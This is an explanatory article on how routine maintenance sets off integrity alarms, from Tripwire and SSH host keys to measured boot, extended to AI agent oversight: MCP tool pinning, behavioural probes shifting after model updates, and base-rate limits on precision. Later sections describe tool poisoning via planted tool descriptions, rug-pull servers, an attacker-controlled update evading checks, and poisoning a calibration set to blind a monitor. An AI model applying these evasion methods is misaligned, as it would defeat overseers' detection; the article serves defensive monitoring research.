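# False alarms from routine updates and the erosion of AI oversight

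## What is an integrity alarm, and why does routine maintenance set it off?

An integrity alarm is an automatic warning that something meant to stay fixed, or to change only with permission, has changed. It may cover program files, configuration settings, cryptographic keys or the code that starts a computer. Organisations monitor these because intruders often alter them, for example to leave themselves a way back in.

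Routine maintenance can set off the same alarms as an intruder because it alters the same things. Administrators install security patches, replace keys and update firmware, and any of these jobs can trigger an alarm. On most systems maintenance is frequent and intrusion is rare, so most integrity alarms need no action. People who receive many such alarms may respond to later ones more slowly, less often or less carefully, which researchers call alarm fatigue. They may then miss the alarm for a real attack, or may already have switched it off. The problem extends to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. People oversee these agents partly through automatic warnings, and the agents' own components change often.

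### Recording a baseline and comparing against it

A monitor first needs a baseline, a record of the good state to compare later states against. Monitors usually store a cryptographic hash of each file instead of a full copy, because full copies could double the storage needed. A hash is a number of fixed length that a program calculates from the file's entire contents. The same contents always produce the same hash, and changing even one character produces, for practical purposes, a different one. If the hash function is sound, an intruder also can't feasibly construct a malicious file that matches a recorded hash.

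An administrator runs the monitor on a system that appears clean and stores the file hashes where an intruder cannot alter them. Later, the monitor hashes the files again and raises an alarm if any file's hash has changed.

Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, described an early and widely used program of this kind, which they had released for Unix computers in November 1992. Before then, administrators often compared only a file's length, date and owner, which an intruder with full access could keep the same while changing the contents. Short checksums offered little more protection. On a workstation of the time, someone could hide a change to the login program from a 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds and from a 32-bit one in about four hours. The 128-bit hash functions did far better. Kim and Spafford found no matching hashes among 254,686 files, and a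 search for a match on 130 workstations over several weeks found none either. Researchers have since broken some of the functions that Tripwire used, but current monitors can use stronger ones such as SHA-256.

With a sound hash function, a mismatch is nearly conclusive evidence that a file has changed. But the monitor only compares a number calculated from the old contents with one calculated from the new, and neither number contains any information about who made the change or on whose authority. If an administrator replaces a file on one machine and an intruder replaces the same file on an identical machine, the monitor reports a mismatch on both.

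Even a full inspection of the new contents may not show whether the change was authorized. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes an attack in which someone who controls a download server offers computers a genuine but outdated software package with known security holes. The legitimate publisher produced every byte of that package, and an administrator may have approved and installed the same version a year earlier. Authorization depends on the circumstances of a change, so information about it has to come from outside the file.

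### A file integrity monitor after a software patch

Suppose a company monitors the program files on a web server, and the software's publisher releases a security fix. The server's package manager (the program that installs and updates software) downloads the fix, checks the publisher's digital signature, replaces a dozen files and runs a script that edits two configuration files. At the next scan, fourteen files no longer match their recorded hashes. *File integrity monitoring*, the documentation for the open-source monitor Wazuh, gives a default scan interval of 12 hours. The alarms may therefore arrive half a day after the patch and reach someone who had no part in installing it.

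Wazuh can also record which user and which process changed a file. This helps, since a file replaced by the package manager on patch day looks much less alarming than one replaced by a web visitor's session. But the record doesn't show whether the change was authorized, because an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account will appear in it as that administrator.

Kim and Spafford anticipated much of this problem. They noted that most files on a working computer are expected to change, and that long reports full of unimportant changes make readers more likely to miss an important one. Tripwire therefore let administrators specify, for each file, which attributes could change without a report. For instance, a log file could grow without raising an alarm, but a change of owner would still raise one. These settings work well for files that change in predictable ways, but they help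 much less with program files, because a security patch and a malicious replacement both alter the contents.

Once an administrator decides that a change is harmless, they have to add the new state to the baseline, or every later scan will raise the same alarm. Tripwire offered a mode that prompted the administrator about each changed file in turn. Kim and Spafford advised against automating this step too far because they considered reviewing baseline updates as important as reviewing the alarms. If an administrator accepts an intruder's file by mistake, it becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor will raise no further alarm about it.

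Kim and Spafford later collected accounts from users of Tripwire, which they estimated was running at several thousand sites. In *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994), they counted at least seven cases in which it had alerted administrators to intruders. They had also received dozens of accounts from sites that used it to keep track of their own staff. Some administrators at these sites had found hundreds of changed program files, then learned that a colleague had made the changes without telling anyone. Users chose which stories to send in, so the figures do not give a rate of false alarms, but the accounts show that unannounced maintenance was setting off integrity alarms within two years of Tripwire's release.

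Kim and Spafford counted detecting the colleagues' changes among the program's successes, because the alarms helped sites enforce their rules on announcing changes. Whether an alarm needs action therefore depends partly on what its recipient is responsible for. An unannounced update may matter a lot to the person who manages changes but not to someone looking for intruders.

In a section headed "Static file systems aren't", the same paper reports that files kept changing for reasons administrators had not foreseen, and that the ability to update the baseline became one of the features they valued most. Kim and Spafford had resisted adding it for several months because they feared that easy updates would make administrators careless with the baseline. They also knew of a site that had taken its baseline from a machine it believed was clean, but it was the first machine the intruders had attacked.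 A monitor using that baseline would treat the intruders' files as correct.

### The SSH warning after a server replaces its key

The same comparison protects connections made with SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to remote machines and exchanging data with them. Each server has a host key with a private half that stays on the server and a public half that the server sends to anyone who connects. On the first connection, the user's SSH program stores the public half as the baseline. On every later connection, it compares the key it receives with the stored one.

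A mismatch may mean that an attacker has placed a machine between the user and the server to impersonate the server, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. It may also mean that the server's owner has replaced the key. The standard warning begins with a statement in capitals that someone may be "DOING SOMETHING NASTY", followed by "It is also possible that a host key has just been changed."

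Many software developers saw this warning on 24 March 2023. That week GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing program code, had discovered that the private half of one of its host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository. GitHub said in *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) that it replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC as a precaution and had no reason to believe anyone had abused the old one. Users whose computers had stored the old key received the warning, while those who connected with GitHub's two other types of key noticed nothing. Some users may have seen the warning before the replacement, because the new key was briefly live from around 02:30 during preparations.

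On a mailing list for Perl developers, one user asked whether GitHub had changed its key or whether he was seeing an attack. He had already found that deleting the stored key made the warning go away. The reply, *Re: github changed ssh key?* (Mottram, 2023), confirmed the change and linked to GitHub's announcement. The SSH program had no way to determine which it was, so the user had to rely on another person and a web page. Automated systems could not ask anyone. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, a discussion that Johnson (2023) began on a list at Argonne National Laboratory, a participant reported more than 100 emails about jobs that had failed because of the new key.

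GitHub told users to delete the old key and add the new one, and it published the new key's fingerprint (a hash of the key) so they could check it. Users can tell whether the new key is genuine only by checking the fingerprint. Deleting the old key and accepting whatever key the server presents next clears the warning even during an attack.

The episode also shows the opposite failure, in which a real threat sets off no alarm. While the old key was in use, anyone who had copied its private half and could intercept a user's traffic could have impersonated GitHub. SSH would have given no warning, because the key would have matched the one stored on the user's computer. Users saw a warning only after GitHub removed this risk by replacing the key.

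### Measured boot after a firmware update

Firmware is the low-level software that runs when a computer starts, before the operating system loads. Malicious code at this level could interfere with any monitor that starts later, so an integrity check has to begin with the first code that runs. In measured boot, each component calculates a hash of the next component before passing control to it. These hashes, called measurements, go into a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The current version of the chip has 24 registers for them, according to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026).

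Software cannot simply write a chosen value into one of these registers during start-up. The chip combines each new measurement with the value already there:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement that went into the register and on their order. Changing one early component changes the final value, even if everything after it stays the same.

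In remote attestation, the chip signs a report of its register values and the computer sends it to a verifier, a separate system that decides whether to trust the machine. The verifier compares the report with a baseline of expected values. IETF's *RFC 9334*, the internet standards body's description of remote attestation, calls these reference values and notes that other documents call them "known-good values" or "golden measurements". On Linux, part of the operating system can continue the process after start-up by measuring each program or library before it loads. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, places a machine in a failed state when a file's hash does not match the tool's policy, according to its documentation, *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*.

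A manufacturer's firmware update changes the code that the computer measures, so the new measurements may not match the machine's reference values. Operating system updates cause the same problem later in the chain of measurements. According to Ozga and colleagues, verifiers that rely on lists of approved hashes cannot distinguish a legitimate update from tampering, and the number of false positives makes the monitoring unreliable. An operator may also restart or reinstall a machine that fails the check.

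Ozga and colleagues consider it difficult in practice to prevent these alarms by giving the verifier the new hashes before each update. Software packages depend on one another in complicated ways, the final configuration can vary with the order of installation, and security updates do not follow a predictable schedule. Sasaki and colleagues cite a 2025 case study of Keylime in which Ruffin and colleagues showed experimentally that unexpected operating system updates caused attestation to fail. Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that allowed attackers to evade detection, so frequent alarms about updates did not mean that the system would catch an attack.

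Windows users can run into a version of this problem with BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk. The TPM releases the decryption key only if certain registers hold the expected values; otherwise, the computer asks for a long recovery key. Microsoft's *BitLocker Recovery starts when OEMs perform firmware updates for TPM 1.2* states that, with this older version of the chip, Windows has no indication that a firmware update is under way, and the machine restarts into recovery. Microsoft advises users to suspend BitLocker before installing firmware updates from a computer's manufacturer, and warns that those without a recovery key may lose their data. Suspending BitLocker turns off the check, so until the user turns it back on, an unauthorised change to the start-up code would not trigger the recovery prompt either.

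How often updates set off an alarm depends on what the check covers. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery known issues*, Surface computers can show recovery prompts after firmware updates because BitLocker is set to use registers other than the default two. One of the defaults, register 7, mainly records whose signatures the computer accepts on start-up code, so a correctly signed update usually doesn't change it. A register that holds a hash of the firmware, however, changes with every new version.

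### Certificate Transparency and routine renewals

Certificate Transparency produces alarms somewhat differently. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust many authorities, and generally any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. If an authority makes a mistake or an attacker deceives it, an impostor can get a valid certificate for a site without the owner's knowledge.

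Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible by having authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Anyone can read these logs, and their design allows new entries but exposes any attempt to alter old ones. Major browsers require evidence that a certificate has been logged. The logs give a domain's owner a chance to discover a bad certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. Few owners will read the logs themselves, so monitoring services read them and send alerts.

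*Certificate Transparency Monitoring* describes one such service from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic and security for many sites. The service emails a domain's owner whenever a certificate that covers the domain appears in a log. Cloudflare tells users that most of these alerts are routine, because certificates expire and need replacing. An owner whose certificates last 90 days can expect at least four emails a year for each one, even if no attacker ever targets the site. Cloudflare also obtains backup certificates in case it needs to replace the main one, and these trigger more emails.

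File monitors and SSH compare the new state with a stored one before raising an alarm. The Cloudflare service, as documented, reports every new certificate and leaves the comparison to the owner, who has to know which ones to expect. Cloudflare suggests checking whether the certificate appears in the Cloudflare dashboard, and taking action if the issuer is unfamiliar or the website has recently had problems. Checking the issuer would expose an attacker who used an unfamiliar authority, but not one who had deceived the owner's usual authority, because the alert email would look much like one for a renewal. The alerts are off by default.

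### Detector errors and benign triggers

In each of these cases the alarm was accurate. The files had changed, GitHub had a new key, the firmware was different and an authority had issued a certificate. Such alarms are false only in the sense that they needed no response.

Security analysts make a similar distinction. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that receive and investigate an organisation's security alarms. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were what another analyst called benign triggers, alarms that correctly report a legitimate event. For example, a monitoring tool correctly identified outdated versions of Java, a widely used software platform, but many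 companies ran them knowingly, so the tool produced a large number of these alarms.

A detector error, by contrast, is an alarm for an event that did not happen. In one example from the interviews, a furniture seller stocked a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the company's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts in the study tended to reserve the term "false alarm" for errors like this one. In the broader sense, a false alarm is any alarm that turns out to need no action, which covers both detector errors and benign triggers.

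Detector errors and benign triggers have different remedies. Better detection can reduce detector errors. A rule that examined the context of the words "drop table" would stop flagging mentions of furniture, much as longer hashes nearly eliminated accidental matches between files. With a benign trigger, the monitor has identified the event correctly, so a better detector has no mistake to correct. Improved detection may even produce more benign triggers. A company that extends its monitoring from a thousand files to ten thousand will catch more intrusions, but it will also receive accurate reports of far more patches.

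To avoid raising an alarm over an authorized change, the monitor needs a record that the change was permitted, such as one from the system that installed the patch, and a reason to trust that record. The monitor can instead be configured to ignore the file, but then it won't report an intruder's change to that file either.

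## Which alarms does the upkeep of an AI agent set off?

An AI agent has more parts to maintain than a web server. It has a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's request), tools, permissions that limit what it may do with them, and credentials such as passwords and keys. Routine upkeep changes all of these, as well as the monitors that operators run over the agent.

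| Part of the agent | What watches it | What an authorised change looks like to the watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A hash of the model's files or a check of its version name; monitors that score behaviour | A mismatch, and often a shift in the scores of ordinary actions |
| System prompt | A hash of the text; the same behavioural monitors | A mismatch after any edit, even a corrected typo |
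| Tool definitions | A stored hash of each description; test calls to the tool | A mismatch, or an unexpected answer |
| Permissions | Signed tool definitions; access logs | A request to approve the tool again, or a new entry in the log |
| Credentials | Host-key and certificate checks; login records | An unfamiliar key on a familiar account |
| The monitor | Its stored thresholds and reference data | More or fewer alarms, with no change in the agent |

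An operator who rents a model from its developer usually can't hash the model's files and has to rely on its version name and behavior.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that a tool's provider sign a definition listing every permission the tool requires. If the provider changes the definition, the user has to approve the tool again. A provider who adds access to a folder for a harmless new feature would therefore trigger the same approval request as one who adds it to steal files. The signature shows who made the change, but that helps little if the provider is the attacker.

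When an operator replaces an agent's key, the services the agent logs in to may record what looks like an intruder adding a key. An agent can also run into alarms when a service replaces its own key. One that connected to GitHub over SSH in March 2023, after GitHub replaced its host key, could have stopped at the same warning as the automated jobs did.

### Pinning a tool's description

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Developers publish MCP servers, which offer tools described in plain language. The agent's software copies the descriptions into the model's input so that the model can choose among the tools. An attacker who edits a description can therefore give the model instructions, such as to read a password file before doing anything else. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.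 They call a server a "rug pull" if it is harmless until people trust it and then turns malicious.

Pinning applies the file monitor's method to these descriptions. A program stores a hash of each description when the user first approves the tool, and these hashes serve as the baseline. Invariant Labs, a security company, included pinning in its scanner MCP-Scan as a defence against rug pulls. If the description was clean when the user approved it, a later malicious edit will show up as a mismatch, but so will a corrected spelling mistake.

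According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current client programs do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. To be alerted to malicious edits, users have to add pinning, which also alerts them to legitimate ones.

Developers often make honest edits to their tools. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers and compared the tools in the first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Someone who had pinned the full definition of every original tool and then installed the latest versions would have found more than half of those tools mismatched or missing. Rewritten descriptions and new tools were the most common changes in servers published through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript programs.

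Obvious malicious edits seem to be very rare. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for wording typical of tool poisoning and found no cases, so the likely maximum is about four servers. The scan searched for text patterns, so it would have missed well-disguised instructions. Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. Slightly over half had changed their registry description, software packages or network address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. A rug pull could look exactly like such a move, though Kraishan thinks that "most are surely routine migrations". Neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish the routine moves from rug pulls.

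Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, hashed the entries of 19,099 servers in the same registry in 120 snapshots over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed and 3.3% had a new description. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed at least ten times never changed, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of the changes. Kraishan's figure is higher partly because it leaves out servers with only one published version and covers up to eleven months. By the end of the period, Bharti was counting about 39 changed descriptions a day among nearly 19,000 servers. At that rate, an organisation that used 50 servers chosen at random would get about three alarms a month if every changed description set one off.

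Three alarms a month is manageable, but an organisation that relied on a few of the busiest servers would see many more, and new servers change more often than old ones. Bharti's figure is also only a rough guide to pinning, because the registry's descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters. The registry omits the longer tool descriptions that the model reads, and neither Bharti nor Kraishan measured how often those change.

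A mismatch may be worth checking even when the edit itself is probably harmless. In Kraishan's data, servers that had changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness, such as accepting connections from anyone. Kraishan suspects that careless development leads to both the changes and the weaknesses, though the data can't establish the cause. Still, a server that keeps changing may deserve closer inspection than one that doesn't.

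### Changes that leave the description alone

A provider can change what a tool does without changing its description, and pinning will then raise no alarm. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, then repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers, although every server kept the same version number.

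None of the seven showed signs of malice. Three reported the weather, so their answers changed when the weather did. One recommended pages of technical documentation, and its answers gradually changed until they had nothing in common with the originals. The other three changed when Chen and colleagues reinstalled their servers at the same versions, because the reinstall brought in a different release of a supporting library with differently worded error messages.

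ProbeID, a system built by Chen and colleagues, uses this procedure to check tools. When an operator approves a tool, they record its answers to a set of test requests. ProbeID later repeats some of the requests and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In a trial with 16 tasks, the researchers replaced some of an agent's tools with corrupted copies that had identical descriptions. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The corruption that ProbeID missed came from two tools whose test requests did not test the altered behaviour. In 269 checks of unchanged tools, ProbeID refused none.

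In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated three kinds of legitimate updates to tools. ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose error messages they had reworded, and five of the seven locally run tools whose answers had gained an extra field. It accepted changes in number format and field order because it standardises those before comparing answers. Chen and colleagues consider the refusals correct and expect the operator to record a new set of answers after each update. This is the same task as updating a file monitor's baseline and carries the same risk.

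Other monitors examine a tool's replies during normal work instead of sending test requests. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested one called SHIELD in *TrustShiftProbe*. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.7% of harmless calls, ranging from 1.0% to 15.5% depending on the type of attack it was looking for. At the average rate, an agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 770 false alarms daily, even without any updates.

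### How a new model shifts a monitor's scores

A typical behavioural monitor scores how suspicious each action or prompt looks, instead of comparing hashes, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The operator chooses the threshold by scoring a sample of ordinary activity and picking a value that few of the scores reach. This sample, the monitor's baseline, reflects the model that was running when the operator collected it.

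Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and their scores follow a normal distribution. The operator sets the alarm threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which flags 0.1% of the actions and produces 10 false alarms a day. Then the operator installs a new version of the model that phrases its commands a little differently, and the mean score rises by one standard deviation. The threshold is now only 2.09 standard deviations above the mean, so about 1.83% of the actions reach it. The operator gets about 183 false alarms a day, although the agent is doing nothing more dangerous than before.

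The general formula is:

share flagged = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

Here T is the threshold, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The same shift of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by about five, a rate of 1% by about nine and a rate of 0.1% by about eighteen. A wider spread has a similar effect. If σ grows by half and the mean doesn't change, the operator in the example gets about 197 alarms a day.

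The mean can also fall. After a drop of one standard deviation, the operator would see a false alarm only about once every five days. But the scores of harmful actions may well have dropped too, in which case the monitor would miss more of them.

### False alarms measured after model updates

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They used probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) to score how likely the prompt is to be harmful. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

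That test, like most of the first nine, replaced a "base" model with a version trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine, but few operators would make such a large switch as routine maintenance. Most of the other nine tests updated models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in six. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the difference to the type of update, because they also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups.

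Four of the later tests covered an update an operator might well install, a new release of an instruction-following model. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 multiplied false alarms by about 2.3. Newer releases of Qwen and Phi made little difference. With Mistral, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who judged the monitor by its false alarms would have thought it had improved.

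In all ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The updates had made it more likely to flag harmful and harmless prompts alike, so the downside was extra work for whoever reviewed the alarms.

Training intended to make a model safer caused especially large shifts. Shire and Kim gave one model a short course of extra training on general instructions, and the false-alarm rate in the worst layer of the network reached 1.6 times its target. After a course of the same length on a safety dataset, it reached 21 times the target. Changes to the system prompt may also matter. After the Llama update, which added a default system prompt, the probes flagged 5.2 times as many safe prompts from a set written to sound dangerous. After the Qwen update, which altered the default system prompt, they flagged 2.4 times as many. The models had changed at the same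 time, so Shire and Kim could not separate the two causes.

Checking the monitors by their AUC, as researchers often do, would have missed all of this. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tracked AUC across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update and other settings. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same while many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In Shire and Kim's 18 tests, AUC never moved by more than 0.006, and none of the probes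 met Duan's criteria for a failing monitor.

These results come from single prompts to fairly small public models, and an agent's actions over a long task might shift by more or less than this. The results still show that a false-alarm rate measured on one version of a model is weak evidence of the rate on the next.

### Tests that ignore harmless shifts

One response is to raise an alarm only if a change does damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for models whose input data change over time. The test compares the model's error rate in use with its error rate on the original data and gives a warning only when the evidence shows a significant increase, so data changes that don't hurt performance should not set it off.

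The test also limits the false alarms that accumulate when people check a monitor repeatedly. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on fresh data every day, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true error rate at every moment simultaneously, with a stated probability. An operator can check them as often as they like without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

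Later work extended the approach. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that, on average, warns sooner when the harm is greater. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

All of these tests depend on information about the model's errors. A forecast of tomorrow's sales can be checked the next day, but checking a monitor of AI agents requires someone to establish which actions were harmful, and there may be very few harmful actions to learn from.

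Whether a change is harmful is also a separate question from whether it was authorised. An authorised update that makes the agent worse will set off a test of this kind, and the operator will probably welcome the alarm. A malicious change that does damage only in rare circumstances could leave the average error rate unchanged and go unnoticed.

Shire and Kim compared checks that an operator could run after an update without labelling any new prompts, using 156 combinations of model update and network layer. A standard statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, but gave a warning in 45.7% of the cases that were fine. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate directly caught 91.8% of the changed cases and gave a warning in 10.2% of the fine ones. Duan's AUC criteria caught 1.9% of the changed cases.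 The direct estimate needs only the new model and a stored set of harmless prompts, so an operator could run it before the update goes live.

An attacker can still get past it. When Shire and Kim acted as an attacker who controlled the update, three of their five attempts reduced detection of one of the three kinds of harmful prompt they targeted, and neither the direct estimate nor the AUC check gave a warning.

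### Alarms caused by the monitor's own upkeep

If an update shifts the scores, the operator can choose a new threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target. But the operator then has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When the researchers slipped ten well-chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

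Monitors can also produce false alarms through their own faults. Bharti ran a scanner that judged MCP servers by their registry descriptions, and later checked whether 18,543 of its verdicts still matched the published text. The check reported 781 mismatches. Of these, 34 were detector errors that arose because the scanner had removed stray spaces before hashing each description and the check had not, so identical descriptions produced different hashes. Another 379 arose because the scanner had read an out-of-date copy of the registry and judged text that was no longer published. The remaining 368 came from publishers editing a description after the scanner had judged it. The monitoring system therefore caused more than half of the reported mismatches.

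Chen and colleagues saw a similar case when someone renamed a folder on the computer that ran their tests, and a file tool began to list an extra directory. They left this case out of their count because the tool's software had not changed.

### The engineers who receive the alarms

People who maintain machine-learning systems dealt with such alarms before AI agents became common. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in regular use, and alarm fatigue was among the difficulties that came up. They recruited participants through professional contacts and online groups during 2021 and 2022, until new interviews produced no new themes. They published a later version as *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024).

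Interviews with 18 people can show that engineers experience the problem, but not how common it is or how many alarms a typical update causes. Shire and Kim counted false alarms after updates, as did Chen and colleagues, but in experiments where no one had to respond to the alarms. None of these studies followed a working team through an update to an AI agent and recorded how many alarms arrived and how many the team investigated.

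## Why can an accurate alarm be false almost every time?

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on three numbers: the share of attacks that set off an alarm (the hit rate), the share of harmless events that set one off (the false-alarm rate), and the share of all examined events that are attacks (the base rate). The base rate depends on where the monitor runs, so the same monitor can be useful in one organisation and nearly useless in another.

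A medical example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But so do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

The same counting works for any alarm. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

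precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all events that are attacks and set off an alarm. The bottom line adds the harmless events that set one off, so it covers every alarm. This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Dividing real alarms by false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

real alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × h / f

In the medical example, h / f is 99, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 99. Because the odds start at 1 to 9,999, they rise to only 1 to 101.

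### Axelsson's argument about rare intrusions

The medical example comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which also applies the formula to a small office network. Axelsson assumed that the network wrote a million log entries a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten entries. If ten entries count as one event, two of the 100,000 events each day are intrusions.

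On these assumptions, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would correctly classify 99.9% of harmless events but still produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

The hit rate affects precision much less. If the better detector caught only 70% of intrusions, its precision would fall from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for a detector is its ability to avoid false alarms. In published tests, he found several detectors with false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the required rate, but he suspected that at least one set of tests had overstated the detectors' accuracy because the harmless traffic hardly varied between training and testing.

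Axelsson called his base rate subjective, and his model treats all intrusions as one kind of event. An intruder who leaves traces in hundreds of events gives a detector more chances to catch them than the model allows. But these objections concern the inputs, so anyone with better figures can put them into the same formula. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still count the low base rate among the main causes of alarm fatigue.

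The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than most operators should expect to see. One simple detector that they trained had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, about 80% of its alarms would be correct. That share would fall to 7.6% if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, and to 0.4% if they hijacked 0.1%.

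The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless activity. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alarms would be real attacks if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A false-alarm rate is therefore an average over the harmless activity the testers included, and they can't predict how a monitor will behave during an update if their test included no maintenance.

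A stronger monitor helped on one benchmark but not on another. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, in which a language model reads an agent's actions and judges whether they still serve the user's request. On recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, the version using Llama 3.3 caught 90% of attacks and flagged 17.3% of harmless runs, while the version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 88% and flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, their precision would be 9.6% and 32%. On the second benchmark, Claude flagged more harmless runs than Llama did, and its precision would be only 5.4%. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied a monitor that detects when agents quietly fail at a task. Its precision is low when failures are rare, so they recommend using it to decide which runs people review first.

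### A perfect change detector

Axelsson was mainly concerned with detectors that make mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he also told designers to avoid any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, including activity that appears only later. An integrity monitor can't follow this advice, because its job is to report changes and most changes are harmless.

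Suppose the monitor is perfect, so that it reports every change and never reports one that did not happen. If the events are changes and the "attacks" are unauthorised changes, the hit rate is 1. The false-alarm rate is also 1, because every authorised change sets off an alarm too. The formula then reduces to:

precision = b

The precision of the alarm is just the share of changes that are unauthorised.

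An organisation with 500 AI agents might make six authorised changes a month to each one, such as editing a system prompt, replacing a key or installing a new version of a tool. If every change triggers an alarm, that makes 500 × 6 × 12 = 36,000 false alarms a year. If an attacker also makes one unauthorised change that year, 1 alarm in 36,001 is real.

To improve this figure, the organisation has to recognise authorised changes and silence their alarms. If it silences 99% of them, 360 false alarms remain and 1 alarm in 361 is real. At 99.9%, 36 remain and 1 in 37 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to recognise all but one of the 36,000 authorised changes.

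These inputs are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. With ten unauthorised changes a year instead of one, and no silencing, 1 alarm in 3,601 would be real. If the organisation ran twice as many agents but faced the same number of attacks, the precision would halve.

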